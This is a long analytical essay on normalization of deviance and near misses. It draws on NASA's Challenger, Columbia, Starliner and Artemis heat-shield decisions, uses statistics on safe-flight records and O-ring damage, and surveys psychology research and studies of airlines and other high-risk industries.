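NASA reacted differently to the foam loss on STS-114 than it had to the one on STS-112 in 2002. It suspended shuttle flights the next day and did not launch again for almost a year, whereas the next shuttle after STS-112 had flown within seven weeks. The STS-114 crew also inspected Discovery's heat protection in orbit, which NASA had not done for Columbia.

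For the next mission, STS-121, NASA removed the long ramp but kept dozens of smaller ice-frost ramps, which could also shed foam. At the readiness review in June 2006, O'Connor, now back at NASA as head of safety, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned these ramps. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the orbiter, the crew could wait on the space station for another shuttle. He also wanted to avoid crowding the remaining station flights into the last years before the shuttle retired. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objections but did not try to block the launch, because they agreed that the crew could wait safely on the station. Discovery flew on 4 July 2006 and returned safely.

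NASA's leaders knew about the danger this time, and the agency still classed it as serious, so neither structural secrecy nor normalization explains the decision well. It was closer to knowingly accepting a risk, mainly to the vehicle. But schedule concerns were still part of the reason for flying, and the officials responsible for safety and engineering could not stop the launch on their own.

The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing another crew, and retired in 2011. Charles Camarda, an STS-114 astronaut, thinks the engineering culture did not improve much. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), he accuses engineers of justifying shuttle flights that had defective wing panels by calling a damage model conservative when it was not.

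### The crewed Starliner flight of 2024

Boeing built the Starliner capsule under a NASA contract to carry astronauts to the space station. In June 2024, on its first flight with a crew, the capsule lost five thrusters as it approached the station and could no longer move forward. It docked only after four of them started working again. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September. The two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, had expected to stay for one or two weeks but returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

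Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. Tests before the first flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits allowed. An independent investigation team found that NASA had accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" (*We failed them*, The Space Review). When NASA released the team's report in February 2026, its new administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that earlier investigations had often stopped at the immediate cause or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly" (NASASpaceflight, 2026). NASA had handled the O-ring and foam problems similarly.

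Some of the people the team interviewed felt they had to prove the Starliner capsule unsafe, as engineers had felt before both shuttle accidents. One said that arguing against the optimists was like "pushing a rock uphill." The team traced part of the problem to NASA's wish to have two companies that could carry crews, because if Starliner failed, NASA would have only SpaceX. NASA acknowledged that it had let this goal influence its engineering decisions.

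NASA also deserves some credit for how it handled the flight. The investigators praised the decision to dock, because backing away might have made the thruster problem worse and put the crew in more danger. NASA was also cautious in returning the capsule without its crew, though having a SpaceX capsule available made that decision much easier. During the return, a different thruster failed, leaving only one to control the capsule in one direction. If that one had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. In response to the investigation, Boeing said it had made substantial progress on the technical faults and changed its culture.

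NASA did not classify the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026, about 20 months after the thrusters failed. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel argued that an earlier declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew got home. Isaacman promised that no more crews would fly on Starliner until engineers understood and fixed the technical causes. He had not been in charge in 2024, so he was freer to criticize the decisions than the people who made them.

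### Orion's heat shield

Orion is the crew capsule for NASA's Artemis Moon program. Its heat shield has 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away predictably during reentry. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022, chunks of char broke off instead. Inspectors found more than 100 damaged spots, some over an inch deep, according to a report reposted on *Raumfahrt*.

NASA's engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the shield's Avcoat and cracked it. They blamed the capsule's skip entry, in which it dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then came down for good. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains that the parts of the shield that let gas through more easily had not suffered the same damage, which supported this explanation. For Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, NASA kept the shield it had already built and changed the reentry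 path, though it still expected to lose some char.

Camarda thought NASA was repeating the mistakes that led to both shuttle accidents. Its model for predicting cracks relied on samples 4 to 6 inches across, and he argued that it could not predict how cracks would grow or how pieces would break off a heat shield 16.5 feet wide. He compared the model to Crater, which engineers had misapplied to Columbia's foam strike. He also calculated from a NASA chart that 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first dip into the atmosphere. If so, changing the reentry path would do little to prevent the damage.

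Camarda also objected to how NASA dealt with critics. On 8 January 2026 Isaacman held a meeting where outside experts could question the engineers, but he opened it by saying he had accepted the decision to fly. Camarda says he was not allowed to present his case. He also complained that NASA had redacted almost all of an independent review team's report.

That team had its own doubts at first. Paul Hill, a former NASA mission operations director who spoke for it, said in *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision* that the depth of NASA's testing and the openness of its engineers had persuaded the reviewers. NASA had also tested what would happen if its analysis was wrong and the heat reached the structure underneath the shield. Camarda dismissed this as a desperate last argument, but Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* shows that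 the tests eased some of the fears of another opponent of the flight.

Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. NASA later counted nine spots where char had broken off the heat shield, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and was still testing the shield in October, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). Hill, this time speaking as a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying."

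NASA handled this problem better than it had handled the foam or Starliner's thrusters. It treated the damage as a serious anomaly, spent years looking for the cause, and changed the flight to address what it found. The weakest part of its response was the January meeting, which came too late for critics to affect the decision.

The safe landing is only weak evidence that NASA was right to fly. Before the landing, a critic named Pope told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed, but he put the chance of a heat shield failure between one in five and one in 50. At those odds, a good outcome was likely even if the risk was far too high for a crewed flight. Knowing how a decision turned out also tends to distort people's judgment of it. NASA's decision to fly should be judged on what the agency knew in January.

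The damage count is better evidence than the landing because it tested NASA's explanation. Camarda had expected the new path to make little difference, but the number of damaged spots fell by more than 90 percent. However, this was a single flight, and the shuttle's O-rings had come back undamaged from two consecutive flights just before the cold launch of January 1985.

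## What a run of safe flights can show: the statistics

A safe flight is some evidence that a vehicle is reliable, but the evidence is weak when disasters are rare, because even a dangerous vehicle usually returns safely.

### How much a run of safe flights rules out

Suppose that every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in the loss of the vehicle, and that the result of one flight does not affect the next. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest loss rate that still fits reasonably well with a perfect record:

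$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After *n* safe flights, the 95 percent upper bound on the loss rate is about 3 divided by *n*. If the true loss rate were higher than this bound, a run of *n* safe flights would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening.

NASA flew 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight and 87 between the two accidents, by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's count. The first run gives an upper bound of 11.7 percent on the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight, so it could not rule out one loss in nine flights. The second gives an upper bound of 3.4 percent, or about one loss in 30.

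The shuttle program flew 135 missions and lost two vehicles, a rate of 1.5 percent. At that rate, NASA had about a 70 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights without an accident, and a 27 percent chance of completing the 87 flights between Challenger and Columbia. The early record was what one would expect from a vehicle that killed its crew about once in 67 flights. To show with 95 percent confidence that the loss rate was below 1 in 100, NASA would have needed 299 safe flights in a row, more than twice as many as the shuttle ever made.

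These figures assume that flights are alike and independent, and shuttle flights were neither. NASA kept changing the hardware and the procedures, sometimes because of what it had seen on the previous flight. If a repair works, the older flights make the vehicle look more dangerous than it now is. If standards slip or conditions get harsher, the older flights make it look safer. (The same doubt applies to successive AI models, which may differ from one another more than shuttle flights did.)

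Only four of the first 24 shuttle launches took place with the booster joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below. All four returned safely, but four safe flights give an upper bound of 53 percent on the chance of losing a shuttle. For a launch at 31 degrees, the temperature forecast for Challenger, NASA had no comparable flights and so no bound.

### Feynman and the managers' estimate

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Challenger commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

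Twenty-four safe flights were little evidence for either of these estimates over the other. Such a run had a 79 percent chance if the engineers were right and a nearly 100 percent chance if the managers were. Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely should then have favored the managers by only 56 to 44. After the loss of Challenger on the next flight, the same person should have favored the engineers by almost 800 to 1.

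In a 1985 safety analysis, NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The managers had not derived their figure from a count of flights. Feynman preferred the method of the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such rockets, so its risk from them would be twice that of a single rocket. Most of the rockets Ullian counted were quite different from the shuttle's boosters, but his estimate was based on actual failures.

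But engineers also disagreed with each other. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, estimated that the engines had a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Rocketdyne's figure suggests that some engineers, like the managers, were optimistic.

Feynman's other main complaint was about how officials interpreted damage. Before Challenger's last flight, they noted that in January 1985 gas had eroded an O-ring through only a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so they claimed "a safety factor of three." Engineers normally use a safety factor to allow for unexpected loads and hidden flaws. If a bridge is supposed to carry a load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed, and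 the remaining two thirds of the beam are not a safety factor. The O-rings, likewise, were not designed to erode at all.

A NASA chart from the investigation contains the same mistake. It describes the erosion of a backup ring in April 1985 as "only 1/4 of the estimated safe depth", although gas reached that ring only because the first one had failed to seal.

Thiokol did have a mathematical model of erosion, but Feynman found that it was a curve fitted to data on a similar material. He wrote that making such a model was less of a mistake than "believing the answer!" Some data points lay at twice the value of the curve and others at half, so real erosion could easily be double the prediction. Doubling Thiokol's predicted maximum of 0.090 inches gives 0.180, far more than the 0.095 inches that the company had by then shown a ring could tolerate.

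### O-ring damage and temperature

Counting only lost vehicles ignores most of the evidence, because the O-rings had often been damaged on flights that returned safely. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used this damage to estimate what NASA could have predicted about a cold launch. It covered 23 of the 24 earlier flights, because the boosters from one had sunk. Each flight had six field joints, the type that failed on Challenger, and nine of the 138 joints had shown erosion, blow-by or heat damage.

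They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event depends on something else. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of damage to a joint at *t* degrees Fahrenheit, the model is:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha + \beta t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of damage, which keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 100 percent at any temperature. Fitting the model to the flight data gives α = 5.085 and β = −0.1156, so each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 percent. At 31 degrees the predicted chance of damage is 82 percent for each joint, which means about five of the six joints would be damaged. This estimate is very uncertain because the coldest flight in the data was 22 degrees warmer. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 16 to 99 percent.

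Most damaged joints still held, so an accident was less likely than joint damage. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic field joint failure at 31 degrees, and at least 2 percent at 60 degrees. Waiting for a 60-degree day would have removed most of the risk, but the remaining risk would still have been far higher than the managers believed they were taking.

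A similar calculation in the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* shows where the data ran out. The committee estimated a 95 percent chance that gas would erode the first ring in a given field joint at 31 degrees. On past flights, gas had blown past 7 of 24 eroded first rings, and in two of those seven cases it had also eroded the backup. Multiplying the three figures gives a 7.9 percent chance per joint that gas would erode the backup ring. No backup had ever failed in flight, so engineers would have had to use their judgment to estimate the chance *q* that an eroded one would. For all six joints together, the chance of a failure is:

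$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.0792\,q)^6$$

If *q* is one in four, *P* is about 11 percent. Allowing for uncertainty in the other steps, the committee calculated a 90 percent interval of about 1 to 12 percent. It offered the calculation only to illustrate its method, but even the low end of that interval is a thousand times the managers' figure for the whole shuttle.

On the night before the launch, nobody at Thiokol or NASA made a calculation like this. They compared only the seven flights with damaged field joints, which had launched at 53 to 75 degrees. The coldest and warmest of these flights had the most damage, so the trend seemed unclear. But all 16 flights without damage had launched at 66 degrees or above, and leaving them out hid the effect of temperature. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been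 only about 1 in 250.

The link between cold and damage is easier to see in hindsight. The 1 in 250 figure groups the four coldest flights together because they turned out to have damage, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Engineers also suspected other causes, such as the putty and the leak check. All four cold launches came after NASA raised the leak-check pressure in the field joints, so the higher pressure might have caused some of the damage that analysts later blamed on cold. Temperature still stands out among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, but the odds of seeing the same pattern by chance rise to about 1 in 90.

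With so little data, small changes can also affect how the data look. A University of Waterloo teaching note that reprints part of the 1989 article asks whether people would have read the incomplete plot correctly if the warmest damaged flight had had one damaged ring instead of two. Even the damage count depends on definitions. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* notes that two widely used versions of the data differ, probably because they count slightly different things. The statistics tutorial *Case study* lists two field joint incidents for the January 1985 flight, but the commission's records show three affected rings in those two joints.

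The hindsight objection still does not justify leaving out the undamaged flights. Thiokol had named temperature as a factor a year earlier, and the teleconference was about temperature. A hand-drawn plot of all 23 flights would have been enough to show cause for alarm. It would not have shown what would happen at 31 degrees, but a prediction of anywhere from 16 to 99 percent damage per joint was a good reason to wait.

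### The 99 percent estimate for foam

Before the Columbia accident, NASA made a simpler mistake with its own records. Its headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the bipod ramp would keep its foam on STS-113, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that the left ramp had lost foam on about 10 percent of the missions with usable pictures.

NASA could have noticed the problem without the board's help. STS-112 was the shuttle's 111th flight. If foam came off the ramp on 1 percent of flights, it should have happened about once by then. NASA already knew of four cases, a rate of 3.6 percent.

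That rate was still too low because it counted every unseen ramp as undamaged. Some shuttles launched at night, and on other flights the cameras had no view of the ramp. The board's figure left out missions without usable pictures. It also included Columbia's last flight and two earlier losses that NASA found in old images only after the accident.

The difference mattered for the two flights NASA planned to make before finding the cause. The chance of losing ramp foam on at least one of them was 2 percent at the safety office's rate and 19 percent at the board's.

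To work out the chance of losing an orbiter from either percentage, NASA also needed to know how often loose foam would hit the orbiter and how often a hit would cause fatal damage. A low enough chance of fatal damage could have justified flying even if the ramp lost foam on every tenth mission, but NASA had no tests showing that the chance was that low. The National Academy of Engineering's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (2004) describes a study, begun in 1988 at NASA's invitation, that mapped how tile failures could lead to a shuttle accident. NASA therefore had a model for this kind of analysis long before STS-112.

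### The moving baseline as a rule

The booster engineers' moving baseline can be written as a rule. Let *L* be the current limit and *x* the damage on the latest flight. If the vehicle survives, the new limit is:

$$L_{\text{new}} = \max(L_{\text{old}},\, x)$$

The table applies this rule to the erosion depths from the booster flights, starting with the original standard of no erosion. For comparison, it also uses a fixed limit of 0.070 inches, which by mid-1985 was Thiokol's estimate of the maximum possible erosion.

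| Launch | Deepest erosion (inches) | Moving limit before flight | Above moving limit? | Above fixed limit of 0.070? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov 1981 | 0.053 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 3 Feb 1984 | 0.040 | 0.053 | No | No |
| 6 Apr 1984 | 0.034 | 0.053 | No | No |
| 30 Aug 1984 | 0.046 | 0.053 | No | No |
| 24 Jan 1985 | 0.038 | 0.053 | No | No |
| 12 Apr 1985 | 0.068 | 0.053 | Yes | No |
| 29 Apr 1985 | 0.171 | 0.068 | Yes | Yes |
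| 17 Jun 1985 | 0.023 | 0.171 | No | No |
| 27 Aug 1985 | 0.064 | 0.171 | No | No |
| 30 Oct 1985 | 0.075 | 0.171 | No | Yes |
| 26 Nov 1985 | 0.039 | 0.171 | No | No |
| 12 Jan 1986 | 0.011 | 0.171 | No | No |

All 12 flights were anomalies by the original standard, but only three were by the moving baseline, and none of those came after April 1985. The difference is clearest for the flight of 30 October. Its erosion was deeper than Thiokol by then thought possible, but much shallower than the 0.171 inches that a shuttle had survived in April.

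A baseline that rises with each new record produces fewer and fewer alarms even if the danger stays the same. If damage varies randomly from flight to flight with no trend, the chance that the *n*th damaged flight sets a new record is 1/*n*. Twelve such flights should produce about 3.1 records on average, and the boosters produced three. The lack of new records after April 1985 was therefore not evidence that the joints were getting safer. The baseline also never comes down, and people learn that it is too high only when something breaks.

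The rule was even less useful when applied to the field joints alone. Their deepest erosion occurred on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, so the limit would have stayed at 0.053 inches and no later flight would have exceeded it. On the cold flight of January 1985, the erosion was only 0.038 inches deep, but heat had reached a backup ring, a more dangerous change that someone watching only the depth would have missed.

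NASA never wrote down such a rule, and its reviewers also used calculations and test results. But Lawrence Mulloy came close to confirming the rule in an exchange in *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Robert Hotz, a member of the commission, suggested to Mulloy that NASA's criteria for flying "went up too" as it experienced more erosion. Mulloy asked whether Hotz meant the case in which the first ring had failed to seal, and then agreed.

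Feynman investigated the main engines partly to see whether NASA's problems went beyond the boosters, and he found a similar loosening of standards. NASA had originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as it planned to use an engine in flight. It later applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which eliminated the twofold margin. To defend this limit, officials pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, although two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Some also argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he thought NASA did not know that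 they always would.

### When success is good evidence

It can be reasonable to become more confident after a success, but how much more depends on how unlikely the success would have been if the danger were real. If someone had predicted in 1981 that a quarter of all shuttle flights would end in disaster, 24 safe flights would have been strong evidence against the prediction, because the chance of such a run would have been about 1 in 1,000. The same flights were only weak evidence about whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

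Past experience is also more useful for limiting the conditions of a flight than for deciding how much damage to accept. In the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, Robert Ebeling of Thiokol recalled his colleagues' worry that the forecast was "way below our data base". They wanted to launch only at temperatures in which the shuttle had already flown. NASA could stay within those temperatures by waiting for warmer weather, but it could not control how deeply gas would erode a ring. Knowing that a ring had once survived 0.171 inches of erosion did nothing to keep the next ring within that depth.

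A successful flight is most informative when engineers have already said what they expect to happen and why. *An improved approach for flight readiness assessment* proposes estimating the chance of each type of failure from a model of its physics, then updating the estimate with results from tests and flights. Engineers can then learn from a flight even when nothing goes wrong, by comparing the condition of the hardware with their prediction. The smaller char loss on Artemis II was evidence of this kind.

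By the same logic, the O-ring that failed to seal in April 1985 was evidence against Thiokol's erosion model, even though the shuttle came back safely.

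## Experiments on near misses and studies of other industries

NASA was reassured when shuttles returned safely despite a failed seal. If most people would react this way, other organizations are probably open to the same mistake, but if few would, the explanation may lie mostly in NASA's own history. Psychologists have tested the reaction by giving people a story about a lucky escape and asking them to judge it or decide what to do next.

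### How people judge a lucky escape

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck determined the result, which psychologists call outcome bias. The news site Annabaa (2019) traces the idea to a study of medical decisions in the 1980s. Participants read about the risks and benefits of a doctor's choice, such as offering a patient a heart bypass, and then rated the doctor's judgment. They rated the same choice lower if the patient had died.

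Near misses are more complicated because they combine a good result with a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failed one or a near miss. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the one who succeeded, but rated the manager whose mission failed significantly differently. An organization that judges its managers this way will reward some of them for luck, and those managers will have little reason to change what they do.

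In one experiment on how near misses affect later choices, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on past failures but left out a final paragraph about near misses for one group. People who read about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They explain this by separating the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. On this account, a story about a narrow escape can make a danger feel smaller even to someone who knows the odds.

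Near misses had the same effect when the danger was a natural disaster. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) describes two studies in which people said whether they would buy flood insurance or evacuate before a storm. Those who knew about an earlier near miss were less likely to protect themselves. In the evacuation study, the stated probability of damage also varied, and the near miss still had a strong effect. Expertise did not seem to help much, since a press release on Newswise says that professional risk experts showed the same tendency as the general public.

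If people already know the odds, one more near miss should barely affect their decision. Experimenters can state the odds in advance, so their experiments are good evidence of a bias. But nobody could state the odds for the O-rings, so the experiments can't show how much of NASA's growing confidence came from that bias and how much from ordinary learning.

### Reading a near miss as resilience or vulnerability

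People do not always find near misses reassuring. Dillon's *Close encounters* divides near misses into two kinds according to how people interpret them. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the city can cope with hurricanes, which makes the event a resilient near miss. If they conclude instead that the city was nearly destroyed, the same event is a vulnerable near miss.

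When a nozzle joint failed to seal in April 1985, NASA's chart of the damage to the backup ring made the joint look resilient, but an engineer could equally have written that a single damaged ring was all that had protected the crew from disaster.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling to test how people's interpretation of a near miss affects the risks they take. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterward, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. Information about the harm the event had nearly caused moved people from one interpretation to the other.

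The second reading has a limited benefit. AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, points out that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear about no near miss. A vivid account of what almost went wrong therefore removes the false reassurance but doesn't make people more careful than they were to begin with.

Dillon thinks near misses affect people by changing how they picture the consequences of an event, while their estimate of its likelihood stays about the same. If so, correcting that estimate will not do much. A manager at the October 2002 readiness review could have accepted that foam would come off the tank again and still felt that nothing terrible would happen, because nothing terrible had happened before.

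Leaders may also influence how people interpret near misses. Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, and his colleagues studied anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010. According to Design World, they found that NASA recognized more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals like efficiency, and when leaders emphasized the project's importance. The evidence is useful because it comes from real missions, but the study wasn't randomized. An important mission probably also gets more staff and closer attention, which would turn up more near misses whatever its leaders said.

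### Tests on people in real danger

Dillon, Tinsley and a few regular collaborators ran most of these experiments, and their participants risked nothing by choosing badly. Evidence from other researchers and from people in real danger is therefore especially valuable, but it is more mixed.

In 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian, which reached Category 5, to hit Florida, but it turned away. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone areas by telephone as the storm approached, and surveyed 255 of them again several months later. The average score for worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4, a small but statistically significant change. Concern about the consequences of a flood and estimates of its probability and the repair bill did not change significantly.

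This gives the near-miss effect only modest support. People naturally worry more about flooding when a hurricane is offshore, so some of the drop may have occurred because the threat had passed. The study by de Wolf and colleagues had no comparison group and no measurement from before the storm. The unchanged probability estimates fit Dillon's view that near misses do not change judgments of likelihood. But if near misses make the consequences seem milder, residents should also have expected less damage, and they did not.

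A study of two earlier storms had a different result. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996 after many people there had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that year. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect. According to Dillon, the unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. The study tested the effect of false alarms more than that of narrow escapes, though residents may find the two hard to tell apart.

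Among farmers the effect may be reversed. The 2023 study *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* covered 106 agricultural students in Ireland who had had a close call in the past year. Between 78 and 91 percent of them reported a high perception of risk, depending on the hazard, and the link between close calls and perceived risk was statistically significant. A close call with a bull or a tractor may frighten people, or students who already think farms are dangerous may be more likely to notice and remember one.

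People's expectations about aftershocks seem to follow the pattern from the experiments. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on how the public responded to warnings after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California. Residents whose homes had come through the first shock without much damage tended to assume that later ones would also do little harm.

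These results are easier to reconcile if people's reactions to a near miss depend on how clearly it shows the harm that could have occurred. A farm worker knocked down by a bull knows what might have happened, while a family whose house stayed dry sees no sign of harm. O-ring erosion and chipped tiles fall between these cases because the damage was obvious, but technicians found it in a hangar after the crew was safely home.

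### What airlines learn and what they miss

The airline industry is a good place to look for organizations that learn from near misses, because it has many near misses and few accidents. According to Georgetown University, the International Civil Aviation Organization also defines an incident broadly, as any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation." Investigators can therefore record an event without first proving that it was dangerous.

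Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to see whether their safety improved after accidents and near misses. Airlines learned from their own and other airlines' accidents. They also learned from near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not from near misses without clear warning signs.

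Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid attention to near misses such as a fire on board or ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They looked less closely at an aircraft that rolled on the runway when it should have been standing still, because nobody had yet died that way. Madsen said that airlines nevertheless pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world. He suggested that they look harder at events that they once considered unacceptable but that now happen often.

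So normalization is not inevitable, and an industry can use near misses to become safer. But even airlines tend to overlook faults that have not yet caused an accident, and both shuttle faults were of this kind. No shuttle had been lost to a leaking joint before 1986, or to foam before 2003. An organization working with a new technology will have few past accidents from which to learn which anomalies are serious.

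Airlines also have help that NASA's booster engineers lacked. An LSE review of Carl Macrae's book on airline safety investigators describes rules that make it easier to report errors in a business where people fear accusations of misconduct. It also describes the rules of thumb investigators use to interpret brief departures from normal operations. The investigators' job is to work out what small events mean, while the booster engineers had to interpret the damage while preparing the next launch.

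Good habits may not last, however. Koenig (2023) reported in *Near misses, aborted takeoffs, and ‘runway incursions’* a rise in close calls at US airlines years after the period Madsen and colleagues studied.

The political scientist Larry Heimann uses a "cycle of failure" to explain why caution fades, an idea that Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) summarize in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. A new organization fears causing an accident, so it sets strict limits. Once accidents are rare, it turns its attention to avoiding wasteful spending on precautions that seem unnecessary. It relaxes its limits a little at a time until something goes badly wrong. NASA's cuts in the 1990s fit this description, since officials justified them partly by saying that the agency had overreacted to Challenger.

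The number of anomalies NASA recorded is also consistent with normalization of deviance. Sedlar and colleagues describe research by Dillon and others that charted the anomalies reported on shuttle missions before and after both accidents. Early missions produced far more reports than the missions leading up to each disaster. Dillon's group thought NASA had probably got used to many of the problems without solving them. A falling count isn't enough to show this, because engineers fix problems and a maturing vehicle should produce fewer anomalies. But the booster project is known to have stopped reporting erosion as an anomaly while erosion was becoming more common. The count also covers every type of anomaly, so it is less open to the objection that researchers looked only at the faults that later killed people.

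### Thirty-three studies of high-risk industries

Researchers have applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals, oil rigs, railways, chemical plants and fire departments. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for papers on normalization of deviance or of risk. They found 147 and kept 33, of which 14 were about healthcare. They left out papers that discussed only the shuttle.

Their definition differs slightly from Vaughan's. It describes people who repeatedly depart from standard operating procedures, suffer no harm and gradually lose their sense of danger. Read strictly, it would exclude the O-ring case, in which the deviation was in the hardware.

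Many of the examples therefore involve shortcuts. Clinicians disconnected a patient's monitors before the patient had fully woken from anesthesia, to get the operating room ready sooner. Firefighters skipped safety checks before entering damaged buildings. Some people had better reasons than saving time. A nurse who departs from a procedure may be trying to spare a patient discomfort, and in medicine withholding treatment can be as dangerous as giving the wrong treatment.

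The closest parallel to the O-rings comes from the railways. On some routes, drivers pass one cautionary signal after another without ever seeing a clear one. Because the warning appears on almost every trip, they have come to treat it as normal, as people at NASA did.

Sedlar and colleagues sorted what the papers said into seven themes:

- loss of the sense of risk
- production pressure
- badly designed procedures or workplaces
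- leadership
- culture
- a lack of negative consequences
- how the organization responds to early warnings

Production pressure was among the most consistent factors, appearing in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Loss of the sense of risk appeared in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries but in only three of the 14 healthcare papers. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that the habit of blaming individuals in medicine may keep the subject hidden.

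Several papers reported that a new safeguard can make people less careful, because they think it has solved the problem and feel free to drop older precautions. This makes reforms harder to design. Something similar may have happened with the O-rings, where managers kept counting on the backup ring after NASA had officially stopped doing so.

The quality of this evidence is poor. Of the 33 papers, 21 relied on secondary data, and seven of the rest were case studies. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the papers with a formal tool, since most were conceptual, and treated a paper's presence in a scholarly database as enough evidence of its quality. One person coded the papers. Sedlar and colleagues call their model preliminary and untested.

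The search method is also a problem because it included only papers that were already about normalization. Many of the people who wrote them had presumably read Vaughan, so it is not surprising that they found culture and production pressure. The review shows that people in many industries recognize her account in their own work, which gives it some support. It doesn't show how often the process occurs, or that her explanation fits better than rival ones.

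### The missing base rate

In an experiment, researchers can change one paragraph and see what difference it makes, which they can't do in a case study. But the participants are individuals making a single choice about an imaginary storm or spacecraft, with no colleagues to argue with and no earlier decisions to defend. At NASA the judgment passed through years of meetings in which other people were supposed to challenge it. Meetings like that might correct an individual's bias, or they might turn it into official policy. Dillon raises a closely related question for future research, which is whether reassuring or alarming near misses have more influence on a group when some members have experienced one kind and some the other.

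Case studies do follow organizations over years, but like Vaughan's, they usually start from a disaster. Historians rarely study an organization that accepted the same kind of anomaly for 20 years without an accident, or one that noticed the drift and stopped it, because there is no disaster to explain.

Tinsley observed in 2023 that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow earlier near misses. This can be true even if near misses, or the habit of accepting them, very rarely lead to disaster. Someone deciding whether to worry about an organization today would learn more from knowing how often they lead to disaster.

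Suppose that 1,000 organizations run dangerous technology, ten of them have a disaster, and investigators find normalization of deviance in nine of those ten. The meaning of this finding depends on how common normalization of deviance is among the 990 that had no disaster. The table shows two possible cases.

| | 91 of the 990 had also normalized deviance | 891 of the 990 had also normalized deviance |
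|---|---|---|
| Disasters among organizations that normalized deviance | 9 in 100 | 9 in 900 |
| Disasters among the others | 1 in 900 | 1 in 100 |

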